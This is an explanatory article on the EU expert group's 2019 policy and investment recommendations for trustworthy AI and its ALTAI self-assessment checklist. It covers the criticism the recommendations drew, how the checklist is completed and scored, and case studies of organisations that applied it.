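# The EU expert group's Policy and Investment Recommendations and its ALTAI checklist for trustworthy AI

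## What did the expert group recommend to governments in June 2019?

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) was an independent panel of 52 people from industry, academia and civil society. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, set it up in June 2018 to advise on AI, and it finished its work in July 2020. The group wrote four documents, including a set of 33 recommendations to governments on policy and investment, and the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary checklist that organisations can use to examine their own AI systems. None of these documents had legal force. The Commission drew on the group's work in preparing the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI, which followed in 2024.

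### The group, its mandate and the seven requirements

The group grew out of a strategy paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, which the Commission issued in April 2018. The Commission wanted to raise public and private investment in AI, to prepare for social and economic change, and to secure an ethical and legal framework. It asked the group for two texts in support of that strategy, one on ethics and one on policy. By the European Commission's own account, the group presented its results in June 2019 at an assembly of the European AI Alliance, an online forum with over 4,000 members, of whom 500 attended. The Commission then extended the mandate by a year, which gave the group time to try out its ethics checklist on real organisations and to write two more documents. In order, the four are:

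1. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 8 April 2019, which contained the first draft of the checklist
2. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, 26 June 2019
3. ALTAI, the final checklist, 17 July 2020
4. *Sectoral Considerations on the Policy and Investment Recommendations*, July 2020

Everything else the group wrote rests on the Ethics Guidelines. The group put out a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on it, according to Biometric Update's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI published by European Commission*. In the final version the group defined trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and it applied the definition to the people and processes around a system as well as to the software. It started from four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability) and set out seven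 requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about a system and can step in when it goes wrong.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system works reliably, resists attack and has a fallback if it fails.
- Privacy and data governance: personal data stay protected, and the data behind the system are sound.
- Transparency: people can trace and understand how the system reached a result, and they know they are dealing with a machine.
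- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to users of different ages and abilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: its makers take account of effects on society, democracy and the natural world.
- Accountability: someone answers for the system, auditors can examine it, and people it harms can get redress.

On the day the policy document came out, Gry Hasselbalch, a member of the group and cofounder of the Danish think tank DataEthics, argued that requirements like these change little until someone funds, teaches or enforces them. In *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations*, Hasselbalch (2019) wrote that the Ethics Guidelines were only a first step, and that ethics needs technical work on data protection, staff training, public education, research and legal reform, all at the same time.

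### The proposals

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (the Recommendations) addresses EU institutions and member states. The group saw them as players in the data economy, buyers of AI systems and setters of standards. It sorted its 33 recommendations into four areas where it thought AI could do good (people and society, the private sector, the public sector, and research) and four "enablers" (data and infrastructure, skills, governance and regulation, and funding). Most recommendations have numbered sub-points. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a page of highlights from a Dutch organisation whose three founders contributed to the text, puts the total at more than a hundred.

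The group used its strongest language in its recommendations on people and society. It called for a ban on AI-enabled scoring of individuals on a mass scale. Ní Cheallacháin (2019), in *An EU Approach to AI*, an analysis for the Irish think tank IIEA, suggested that this could be read as implicit disapproval of the scoring system then on trial in China. The group also told governments to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance. It acknowledged that they might feel a "strong temptation" to secure society in this way. In a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019), it warned that a pervasive system would be "extremely dangerous", but softened the warning somewhat by adding "if pushed to extreme levels".

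Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU high level working group on AI* (2019), a summary by lawyers at the firm Covington, lists among the recommendations a requirement that AI systems disclose that they are not human when they interact with people. It also lists a duty of care on suppliers of consumer systems to keep their services accessible. In Recommendation 4.1, the group asked that children grow up free of unsolicited monitoring and profiling, and enter adulthood with a "clean slate", meaning that neither public bodies nor companies would still hold data about them. Hasselbalch, who had pressed for this, thought that adults had mostly grown up unobserved, unlike today's schoolchildren. The group also proposed that workers be consulted and help design the systems they would use.

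For the private sector, the group mainly wanted more companies to use AI, especially small and medium-sized ones, because they account for 56% of Europe's turnover, according to Ní Cheallacháin. It proposed earmarked investment and help with training and technical know-how. It also wanted governments to study a few industries in the short term and, in the medium term, set up "Sectoral Multi-Stakeholder ..." for the strategic ones. These would be standing partnerships between an industry, its researchers and the relevant public authorities.

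The Recommendations treat the public sector as both a user of AI and a source of data. The group wanted public bodies to apply the Ethics Guidelines to the AI they deploy, and member states to digitise public data and teach officials to work with it. It also suggested that public contracts could require companies to hand back data of general public interest that they do not own, so that others can reuse them.

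For research, the group proposed a European research roadmap, incentives for work across disciplines, and a network on trustworthy AI spanning universities and research institutions (recommendation 16.6). Hasselbalch had argued for a network over a single centre because concentrated money tends to concentrate influence. Two philosophers in the group, Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, later wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the group had proposed 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, and that the Commission had ignored the proposal.

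The recommendations on enablers are more varied. On data and infrastructure, the group asked for common European data-sharing infrastructure, ways to give individuals control over their own data, and AI-specific cybersecurity. It also suggested a "data donor" scheme, under which people could give their data for a stated purpose. On skills, it proposed a common framework of AI competences, an annual AI awareness day, and retraining funded from existing EU social funds. DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's trade association, highlighted recommendation 3.4, on forecasting which jobs and skills AI will affect.

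Ní Cheallacháin lists three funding instruments: a new European Transition Fund, the EU's InvestEU programme and, for retraining, a stronger European Globalisation Adjustment Fund. The group also urged member states to agree quickly to the Commission's plans for the next long-term EU budget and to draw up their own investment strategies. In December 2018, the Commission and the member states had already set the headline target of at least €20 billion a year, public and private money combined, for ten years.

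The group was most cautious about governance and regulation. It wanted the EU to systematically review all its laws that bear on AI before writing new ones, and it warned against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation". It supported regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and it opposed legal personality for robots. It also thought riskier systems should face more regulation, and that some might need a compulsory assessment.

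### Firm and weak wording

A government reading the Recommendations could treat some of them as demands and others as topics for a meeting. The verbs differ a good deal, at least as ALLAI and Inside Privacy report them:

| Wording | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Ban | Mass-scale scoring of individuals |
| Refrain from | Disproportionate and mass surveillance; unjustified biometric tracking and profiling; legal personality for AI systems |
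| Require, introduce | Disclosure that a system is not human; a duty of care on suppliers to keep consumer services accessible |
| Adopt | A risk-based approach to new regulation |
| Monitor and restrict | Automated lethal weapons and cyber-weapons |
| Consider | Compulsory assessment of systems with a significant impact on human lives; return of data under public contracts; a data donor scheme; changes to data protection rules; data holdings as a source of market power in competition cases |

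Much of the firm wording concerns what governments themselves do. A couple of narrow duties for companies are also worded firmly, but the proposals likely to cost companies most, compulsory assessment and the return of data, are only things to "consider". Qualifiers weaken even some of the firm recommendations. The group told governments to refrain from *disproportionate* surveillance and *unjustified* biometric tracking, but few governments would describe their own programmes in those words. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) called the limits on emotion tracking "maddeningly vague" and complained that much of the document only recommended further study. The scoring ban is the clearest exception to this weak wording.

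In June 2019 the group planned a series of industry analyses for the rest of that year, to make its advice more concrete by finding out which actions would matter most in each sector. The Sectoral Considerations came out in July 2020 and cover the public sector, healthcare, and manufacturing together with the Internet of Things (networked machines and sensors). The European Commission describes the document as exploring how the existing recommendations might be implemented in these areas, so it applied earlier policy more than it proposed new policy. Several of the 2019 proposals clearly apply here, such as data donation in healthcare or the return of data in public contracts. The timing was poor, because the Commission had already published its White Paper on AI, the policy paper that led towards legislation, on 19 February 2020. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission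 had not waited for the group's final results and had left members to read about the paper in the press.

### Criticism from both directions

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, objected on the day of publication, although its European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, was a member of the group. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* argued that the Recommendations aimed above all to get as much AI into use as possible, as soon as possible, and gave safeguards lower priority. Hidvegi said that Europe needed "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms" rather than more uptake across all sectors.

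The document's layout gives this some support. Safeguards are concentrated in the parts on people and regulation, while the parts on companies, research, skills and funding are mostly about doing more with AI. The weak wording on compulsory assessment also supports it. But "overriding" still seems too strong for a text that opens with people and society and calls for a ban on one use of AI. Access Now itself welcomed the scoring ban, the call for tighter limits on biometrics and the call for criteria for red lines.

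The expert group changed "red lines" to "critical concerns" in its Ethics Guidelines, which include a section on examples of such concerns. In June 2019, Boing Boing wrongly linked this change to the new Recommendations, reporting that Metzinger and Hidvegi had condemned them as "dumbed down". Hasselbalch explained at the time that the change was in the Guidelines, and that the group had kept the contested topics and changed only their heading, apart from AI consciousness, which it moved to a footnote. Metzinger's article "Ethics Washing Made in Europe" appeared in *Der Tagesspiegel* on 18 April 2019, ten days after the Guidelines and about ten weeks before the Recommendations.

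The phrase "red lines" returns in the Recommendations. Under recommendation 29.3, the group asked governments to "institutionalise a dialogue on AI policy with affected stakeholders to define red lines", with prohibition as a possible outcome. ALLAI shortens this to "define red lines", which makes it sound more decided than it is. The group drew one red line itself, on scoring, and proposed a procedure for drawing others later. This was less than the members who wanted red lines had asked for in April, but it would be hard to say that the group dropped the idea.

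Industry-minded critics thought the group had gone too far the other way. Eline Chivot, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, welcomed the sandboxes, the larger data sets and the warning against prescriptive rules. But in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, Chivot saw little evidence that AI made outside Europe is untrustworthy, or that buyers will pay for AI sold as ethical by design. This is a fair challenge to the group's argument that trust is a source of competitiveness, which needs evidence about customers. It is less of a challenge to the scoring ban or the disclosure duty, which have reasons unrelated to competitiveness.

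Chivot's other main point was that the group had kept the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, as the standard of reference without weighing the law's harm to AI development. This is only partly right. The group did not propose a reform, but according to Inside Privacy, it asked policymakers to consider whether data protection rules are too rigid about researchers' access to public data. In the same recommendation, it asked whether the rules protect too little, because their transparency and explanation requirements don't cover non-personal data.

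The British trade body techUK objected in *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that the group had presented its checklist as flexible and voluntary, but was now suggesting compulsory assessments and new oversight before the checklist's pilot had reported. The pilot did open on the day the Recommendations appeared, and its survey ran until 1 December 2019. The group's wording weakens the objection somewhat, because a government asked to "consider" an obligation can wait for the pilot's results before deciding.

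Another of techUK's arguments is weaker. It held that a compulsory assessment ignores existing law, which already bars companies from deploying AI that adversely affects a person's human rights. But a ban on causing harm does not require anyone to check for it beforehand, which is the purpose of an assessment. techUK's remark that data protection law already covers children is similarly weak, because protecting children's data during childhood is a smaller measure than erasing it when they turn eighteen.

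The most searching criticism came from Michael Veale, a scholar of digital policy at University College London. His paper *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020) found "significant deficits" in how the group framed its task, whose expertise it drew on, and what it left out about power and infrastructure in the digital economy. The group's introduction supports his criticism of the framing. The group chose its four areas as places where trustworthy AI "can help achieving a beneficial impact", so it began with the technology and looked for uses. Someone who began with a failing public service might conclude that it needed more staff, but nothing in the group's scheme would lead to that conclusion.

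On expertise, Veale pointed to the members from Access Now and from BEUC, the umbrella body for consumer groups. When the White Paper came out, MIT Technology Review reported the view that the group's report had been "heavily captured by industry". Metzinger and Coeckelbergh called the few ethicists among the 52 members a fig leaf. Hasselbalch disagreed that the group was split between industry and civil society, and described power struggles within each camp. The report's text can't show whether industry captured the group. Since it pleased neither Access Now nor techUK, it looks more like a compromise, though a compromise can still favour one side.

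The criticism about power and infrastructure is too broad, because the group did discuss both. It warned that a lack of good cloud services respecting "European norms and values" could put data and intellectual property at risk. It also asked competition authorities to consider data holdings when they judge market power, and told governments to counter commercial surveillance. But it said little about how a few companies came to control the devices, platforms and tracking systems through which most data pass, or about what would loosen that control. It mostly treated infrastructure as something Europe should build more of.

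Veale also objected that the group did not call for more enforcement capacity, citing the accounts of two British regulators and a European survey of national data protection authorities' resources. Neither ALLAI's fifteen highlights nor Inside Privacy's summary includes a proposal for more staff or money for regulators, which is consistent with the objection but does not prove it. This may be the most practical of these criticisms, because a ban on scoring, a disclosure duty and a review of biometric tracking all need officials who can inspect a system and penalise its owner. The group was far more specific about funding research and retraining than about funding these officials.

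## How did the pilot change the checklist, and how does ALTAI work?

On 26 June 2019, the expert group began testing its Ethics Guidelines' draft checklist on real organisations. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) describes the draft as a tree, in which each of the seven requirements splits into sub-requirements and each sub-requirement into questions. For example, technical robustness and safety had a sub-requirement on resilience to attack, which included a question on whether the organisation had assessed "potential forms of attacks" on its system.

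### The pilot

Participants could respond in three ways, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Those who registered could fill in an online survey until 1 December 2019, organisations could answer a call for in-depth interviews, and members of the European AI Alliance could post examples of good practice on its forum. DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* adds that the survey had separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical respondents, and that the group held fifty interviews with selected companies.

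All three routes relied on volunteers, so the feedback probably came mostly from organisations already interested in AI ethics. These organisations could tell the group whether its questions made sense, but were less able to tell it what an indifferent company would do with the list.

The pilot's best-known figure comes from the Commission's page about it, which states that the process "involved more than 350 stakeholders". The wording in the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* is "over 350 stakeholders participated", which Inside Privacy repeats. It is unclear from the official pages whether a stakeholder is a person or an organisation, whether the total includes people who registered but never finished the survey, and whether it includes the fifty interviews. The figure is therefore safest as a rough measure of involvement, and it does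 not establish that the group received 350 completed questionnaires.

### From the draft list to ALTAI

The feedback showed four areas that needed work: feasibility, content, structure, and the relation to existing rules and best practices. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to the web version, names these areas without giving figures for how many respondents raised each. It then lists nine revisions. The group did not match revisions to faults, but most of the matches are fairly obvious:

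| Fault | Revisions that seem to answer it |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | A shorter, more coherent list; "logic jumps", so that users can skip questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant |
| Content | Questions that are easier to understand; consistent wording; fewer adjectives open to interpretation; more active language |
| Structure | A consistent order of main and follow-up questions; fewer overlaps and duplicates |
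| Relation to existing rules | A clear distinction between legal obligations and recommendations |

The last of these matters because the group lets organisations use the list flexibly and leave out what doesn't apply, but a company cannot skip its duties under the GDPR. If a list mixes legal duties with advice, readers may think the duties are optional too. The group had seen part of this problem in 2019. It warned in the draft that compliance with the list "is not evidence of legal compliance", in a passage that *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces.

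Published counts of ALTAI's questions differ, so it is harder to confirm that the list became shorter. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* (Amram, Cignoni and colleagues, 2022), a paper on an AI tool for detecting melanoma, puts the number at 63. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) applied ALTAI to an emergency braking system for cars, and its numbering adds up to 69 main questions, many with sub-questions.

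The two counts seem to come from different versions of the checklist. Amram and colleagues have 11 questions on transparency and 12 on robustness, while Borg and colleagues have 5 and 21. The first block in the melanoma paper also covers fundamental rights, which the group moved ahead of the seven sections in the final version. The 63 questions are therefore most likely from the 2019 draft, and 69 is the better figure for ALTAI.

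If so, the number of main questions rose slightly, and any saving in effort would have to come from fewer sub-questions or from the jumps. The difference of six may not mean much, though. Borg and colleagues complained that not every item in ALTAI has its own identifier, so a count depends partly on what the reader treats as a main question.

The change in wording is easier to see. One question in the draft was whether the organisation used the system in a "work and labour process". If it did, the organisation had to say whether it had considered how to divide tasks between people and the system, so as to allow "meaningful interactions and appropriate human oversight and control". Amram and colleagues say that interpreting that phrase might require an independent adviser. A company could answer yes without having done much, since it decided for itself what was meaningful and appropriate.

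In ALTAI, the group replaced the general question about oversight with a choice between named arrangements. The organisation states whether its system is self-learning or autonomous, or whether people oversee it in one of three ways, which Borg and colleagues define as follows:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision the system makes.
- Human-on-the-loop: people intervene while designing the system and while monitoring it in use.
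- Human-in-command: people oversee the system's activity as a whole and can switch it off.

Follow-up questions address how good the oversight is. They cover training for the people responsible, ways of detecting harm and a means of stopping the system. The part about work moved to the section on societal and environmental well-being, where five main questions now deal with jobs and skills. The new questions are easier to answer and leave less room for a complacent yes. The group was less successful in removing overlaps, which it had set out to do. Borg and colleagues found that most of the accountability questions still repeated matters from the sections on robustness and transparency.

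### Completing the list

ALTAI exists as a document and as a prototype web tool, and it covers systems that an organisation develops, deploys, buys or uses. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends that a team complete the checklist rather than one person. The team should include the system's designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, the front-line staff who will work with the system, lawyers or compliance officers, and management. Members can come from outside the organisation. The questions come with a glossary, examples in text boxes and references to the Ethics Guidelines. If a team still cannot answer a question, the group suggests getting outside advice.

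Before starting on the seven requirements, the team should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a check of the system's likely effects on people's rights. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Fundamental Rights* offers four sample questions, drawn from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights:

1. Could the system discriminate against people on grounds such as sex, race, religion, disability or age?
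2. Does it respect the rights of the child?
3. Does it protect privacy and personal data in line with the GDPR?
4. Does it respect freedom of expression and assembly?

The questions on discrimination and children each have two follow-ups, one on whether the organisation has a process to test and monitor for harm, and one on whether it has a process to put harm right. The follow-ups on privacy cover the need for a data protection impact assessment (the GDPR's procedure for risky uses of personal data) and safeguards against the risks.

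This first step may be the hardest for a company. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, point out that legislators commonly make such assessments when preparing new laws, but private firms seldom do. They would have expected the group to build the assessment into ALTAI. Instead, a company gets sample questions and has to work out the rest of the method on its own.

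The team then goes through seven sections, one for each requirement. The numbering by Borg and colleagues gives this breakdown:

| Requirement | Subsections, with number of main questions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human agency and autonomy (6); human oversight (5) | 11 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack and security (6); general safety (5); accuracy (5); reliability, fall-back plans and reproducibility (5) | 21 |
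| Privacy and data governance | Privacy (2); data governance (4) | 6 |
| Transparency | Traceability (1); explainability (2); communication (2) | 5 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias (5); accessibility and universal design (4); stakeholder participation (1) | 10 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Environmental well-being (2); impact on work and skills (5); impact on society at large or democracy (1) | 8 |
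| Accountability | Auditability (2); risk management (6) | 8 |

Nearly a third of the main questions concern robustness and safety, which Radclyffe and colleagues take as a sign of how urgent the group thought these risks were. They rank fairness second by number of questions, which is correct only if sub-questions are included, since human agency has one more main question than fairness.

### The web tool

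Barry O'Sullivan, the expert group's vice-chair, built the web version with a team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork, Ireland. University College Cork, which hosts it, describes it as a prototype that takes developers and deployers through the checklist. Users choose from set answers or type in text.

According to its instructions page, ALTAI uses colour to show what each question is for. Questions on a white background are about the system's features. Answers to blue questions contribute to the recommendations. For items in red text, the organisation judges how well it complies with the requirement. The tool then produces a list of recommendations and a radar diagram, which is a web-shaped chart with one axis for each requirement.

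Users do not learn how the tool turns their answers into the diagram. According to Radclyffe and colleagues, it is unclear how much each question contributes to the scores or what the tool does with typed answers. The rights assessment has no effect on the scores, so a company could skip it or do badly on it and get the same diagram.

The recommendations are no easier to trace. In a 2026 study of a product recommender on a Norwegian second-hand sales platform, *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud could not link the recommendations they received to particular answers. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reported lower scores for human agency and societal well-being, but the tool generated no recommendations for either. The colour code may explain this. If the diagram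 depends mainly on the red items and the recommendations on the blue ones, a low score can easily come with no recommendations. Users have no published formula to check this against.

In their disclaimer, the group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements, and they accept no liability for losses from relying on the results. They describe the diagram as a self-assessment meant only to help an organisation find areas for improvement. The results are confidential to the user, but University College Cork's *Privacy Statement* encourages people not to enter personal information or intellectual property on the site. A company with a proprietary model would therefore have to keep its typed answers fairly general.

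### An invented example: ranking job applications

In an invented example, a retail company buys a tool that ranks job applications by comparing them with the records of past employees. Recruiters read the top-ranked applications and rarely reach the rest. The company assembles a team of a recruiter, a data scientist, a lawyer, a personnel manager and the procurement officer who signed the contract.

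The team starts with the rights assessment and considers whether the hiring tool could discriminate. It could favor young men if the company used to hire mostly young men, because applications that resemble those of past employees will tend to come from them. The first follow-up question is whether the company has a process to test for this, and the team answers no. The web tool's scoring doesn't cover the rights assessment, so this answer produces no recommendation and doesn't appear on the diagram. The team has to draw its own conclusion, presumably that the company should compare how the hiring tool ranks men and women, and older and younger applicants, before any recruiter relies on it.

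The other rights questions take less time. The question on children matters only if the company takes apprentices under eighteen. For the privacy question, the lawyer has to establish whether the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment. If it does, the company must carry one out whether or not it uses ALTAI. The question on freedom of expression and assembly covers the freedom to join a union, which nobody on the team had considered. Some applicants mention union work in their applications, and the tool may be ranking them lower for it.

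The team moves on to oversight. The personnel manager wants to record the tool as human-in-the-loop, since a recruiter makes every job offer. The recruiter disagrees, because nobody looks at the applications ranked near the bottom, and for those applicants the ranking is in effect the decision. Human-on-the-loop seems more accurate, if someone monitors the rankings.

Another oversight question is whether the company has a "stop" button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. It has neither. Tokas and colleagues quote a recommendation from the tool to deploy one, so the team can expect something similar. They found that advice hard to interpret for an online shop. It also needs some interpreting for this company, where it would mean a rule on who may suspend the ranking and enough recruiters to read applications by hand while it is suspended.

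The first question in the fairness section is whether the company has established a strategy for avoiding unfair bias in both the data and the algorithm's design. The answer is no, because the company has not established one itself, even though the procurement officer says this was the supplier's job. The company cannot redesign the algorithm, but it can ask the supplier for test results, run its own comparison on past applications, or make the next contract depend on both.

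The team must also state its definition of fairness. Fairness might mean that equally qualified men and women get equal places in the ranking, or that the people at the top resemble the whole pool of applicants. A ranking can meet the first definition and fail the second. Borg and colleagues note that the expert group offers no definitions to choose from, so the team has to find and defend one. If the team also answers "no" when asked whether staff or applicants can report suspected bias, ALTAI would probably recommend setting up a reporting channel. It gave the Norwegian platform much the same advice about privacy complaints.

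The last questions the team answers are about accountability. They cover whether the company can trace how the tool reached a ranking, whether independent auditors could examine the tool, and whether there is a process for checking it against ALTAI again later. For systems that can harm individuals, there is also a question about "redress by design", a built-in way for people to challenge a result and have it corrected. The company has no such procedure. Rejected applicants receive a standard letter that doesn't mention the ranking, so they don't know there is anything to challenge.

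This "no" would probably add one more recommendation. ALTAI is voluntary, and when it appeared, Inside Privacy noted that there was no certification scheme through which a company could show that it followed the list. The company could therefore ignore every recommendation and start using the tool, and its applicants would have no way of knowing that it had filled in the list. The GDPR duties that the lawyer identified would apply whether or not the team used ALTAI.

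## What happened when organisations used ALTAI?

In most published cases, one team filled in ALTAI once. This can show whether the questions make sense, but not whether another team would reach the same scores. Tokas and colleagues tested this in 2026 on the Norwegian second-hand platform's product recommender and got four very different results.

### Four assessments of one system

The company that runs the platform had bought the recommender ready-made. The recommender chooses goods to show each user based on their browsing, past purchases, interests and demographic characteristics. The three researchers, whose backgrounds were in human-computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, first agreed on the boundaries of the system they were assessing. They each tried out the section on human agency and oversight, and discussed the questions they found unclear. Then each completed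 the whole checklist alone, using the web tool. Two senior employees of the company, one from management and one from the technical side, completed it together as a fourth assessment.

Scores run from 0 to 4. Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, explain that users rate their own compliance at the end of each section, from "non-existing" (0) to "fully adequate" (4). The figures for the recommender are approximate:

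| Assessor | Transparency | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 0 | Fairness also 0; the rest low to middling |
| Analyst 2 | 3 | Most about 3; robustness and safety 1.5 |
| Analyst 3 | 3 | Societal and environmental well-being 3.5 to 4; fairness below 1 |
| The company | 4 | Privacy also 4; the other five 1 to 1.5 |

The assessors came closest to agreeing on robustness and safety, which they all scored fairly low. On transparency, their scores covered the whole scale.

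The company's score of 4 for transparency is odd, because its staff could not answer several questions about how the recommender works. The technical lead said, "we have bought standard off-the-shelf products". The two employees may have been thinking of what the company tells its users, which is one part of the transparency section. The researchers also lacked the technical documents, and the web tool has no "don't know" option, so they had to guess. Analyst 1's score of zero could therefore mean that transparency was bad or that the analyst couldn't tell.

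Tokas and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in expertise, access to information, values and how people read broad questions. Better documents could settle most questions about robustness, but not those about fairness or effects on society, where well-informed people can still disagree. The researchers chose not to ask for the supplier's documents because companies that buy AI often have to manage without them. This makes the study realistic, but nobody can tell how far the four would have agreed with full information.

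Either way, the scores are not measurements. If four people weighed the same parcel and their readings ranged from zero to the maximum, no one would trust the scale, and averaging the readings would not help. One study of one recommender can't establish how much ALTAI scores usually vary, but it shows that a single radar diagram is weak evidence about a system unless the reader knows who filled in the list and what information they had.

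When the researchers asked whether the exercise had helped to evaluate the recommender's quality or functionality, the company replied "Very little useful" and explained that the questions seemed aimed at businesses that develop their own algorithms. However, the expert group did not design ALTAI to judge how well a recommender recommends, and the company also called the method very thorough. The researchers were more positive, finding that the process gave them a shared understanding of the requirements and brought up concerns they might have missed. But although the expert group also meant ALTAI for buyers, the researchers concluded that it works best when an organisation built the system itself or has full information from the supplier, when the system has clear boundaries, and when its failures would be serious.

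### Questions that did not apply

Borg and colleagues found in 2021 that part of ALTAI did not fit their emergency braking system, SMIRK, a research prototype that uses radar and a camera to detect pedestrians. They worked through ALTAI as if they were a company that would sell SMIRK to a carmaker. Two of the team's eight members drafted the answers, two more revised them with ethics in mind, and the four from industry checked the result.

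By the paper's numbering, 18 of ALTAI's 69 main questions did not apply. These covered direct interaction with people, accessibility, redress, and everything under societal and environmental well-being. Borg and colleagues reasoned that the carmaker designs what the driver sees and hears, and that a single component has only a marginal effect on society.

Some of these exclusions look too generous. Borg and colleagues ruled out redress because the driver remains responsible for the car. But the main hazard they identified was SMIRK braking for a pedestrian who isn't there. This could cause a rear-end collision, and the people in the car behind might well want redress. Organisations decide for themselves which questions don't apply, so a question excluded by mistake goes unanswered.

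The exercise did lead to some sensible plans. Much of the safety work was already standard in the car industry, but in response to the fairness section, the imaginary supplier would also collect training images from a broad cross-section of the EU population, test the model for bias, and consult groups representing wheelchair users, older people, ethnic minorities and children. Because the supplier is fictional, the case can't show whether a real company would pay for this.

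Developers on a real project also rated the societal questions lowest. Saad, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, asked ten developers and data scientists how much each ALTAI topic mattered to their work. The ten worked on AI-PROGNOSIS, an EU-funded project on predicting the risk and course of Parkinson's disease. Accuracy, privacy and reliability were among the topics that scored between 7.1 and 8.4 out of 10. Effects on work and on society scored 4.8 and 4.7, and the developers treated environmental well-being as unrelated to the project. The survey did not include patients, carers or health professionals, who might have ranked the topics differently.

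### Using the scores and recommendations

Rajamäki and colleagues tried the web tool in SHAPES, an EU-funded project on technology for people over 60 who live at home. Three of its seven pilots took part: a smart mirror with fall detection, a camera system that tracks rehabilitation exercises, and a set of mobile devices for monitoring health away from home. One coordinator per pilot completed the checklist, and the researchers then held a workshop on the results with each pilot's developers and care providers.

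The partners called ALTAI reliable and easy to use. The study gives better evidence for ease of use than for reliability, because only one person assessed each pilot, so there were no second scores to compare. The partners were less happy with the recommendations, which seemed "extensive, repeated, and difficult to understand and use". Fairness alone produced 43 recommendations. All three pilots were advised to reduce their environmental impact and to enter contests for AI that tackles the problem. The researchers wrote a replacement list, but it has about fifty items, and some of them, such as "To implement fair AI systems", are no easier to act on than the originals.

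The scores caused confusion too. Rajamäki and colleagues state that a high score corresponds to many recommendations, which would make it a bad sign. But the labels on the rating scale suggest the opposite, and other users have read high scores as good.

*Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (2025) describes how a team of business and technical members used ALTAI to assess a voice assistant for quality control at the appliance maker Whirlpool. The assistant gives factory staff information and predictions about defects. It scored highest on privacy. It scored lower on human agency and societal well-being, but received no recommendations for either. The team suspected that these scores were lower because some questions did not apply or none of the set answers fitted.

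The low scores may have been right, though. In workshops and interviews, users of the assistant worried that workers would become passive and that the factory would end up without experts who could do the job unaided. Nothing in ALTAI's recommendations would have led the team to these concerns about human agency and skills.

### Answering alone in the Human Brain Project

*Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research* (Stahl and Leach, 2022) describes what happened when people answered ALTAI's questions on their own. Stahl and Leach worked on ethics in the Human Brain Project, a ten-year EU research project in neuroscience and computing that involved more than 500 people. In 2021, ethics reviewers asked how the project's AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. Stahl and Leach turned ALTAI into an online survey and sent it to the whole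 project.

The analysis covered 115 responses. Forty respondents worked with AI, and 14 of these said that their system was "significant", meaning that it interacted with people or guided decisions in ways that could affect them or society. Only those 14 went on to the ethical questions. Eight thought that faults, attacks or misuse could cause damage, three thought that their system might produce discriminatory results, and two thought that it could affect rights such as privacy. One respondent, explaining how ethics had entered the system's development, wrote, "not at all. We are training a feed-forward neuronal network. No ethical concerns". Another acknowledged regional biases in the data but denied that they raised any issue of discrimination.

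Stahl and Leach concluded that the researchers knew the main ethical concerns about AI, but often failed to connect them with their own work or left them for a later stage. Some of this is reasonable, since a scientist doing basic research can't foresee every use. The survey also departed from the expert group's instructions. Individuals answered instead of teams, nobody did a separate rights assessment, and Stahl and Leach had altered some questions. The poor answers are therefore evidence against having people answer alone at least as much as against ALTAI. But Stahl and Leach expected other projects to use ALTAI in much the same way, because it is tempting to send a list of questions to individual experts.

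### How widely do organisations use it?

The published cases can't show what generally happened when organisations used ALTAI, because they come from people who chose to write about it. A company that uses the web tool can keep its results private. Saad and colleagues call ALTAI one of the most widely adopted instruments for building trust into AI development, but give no figures.

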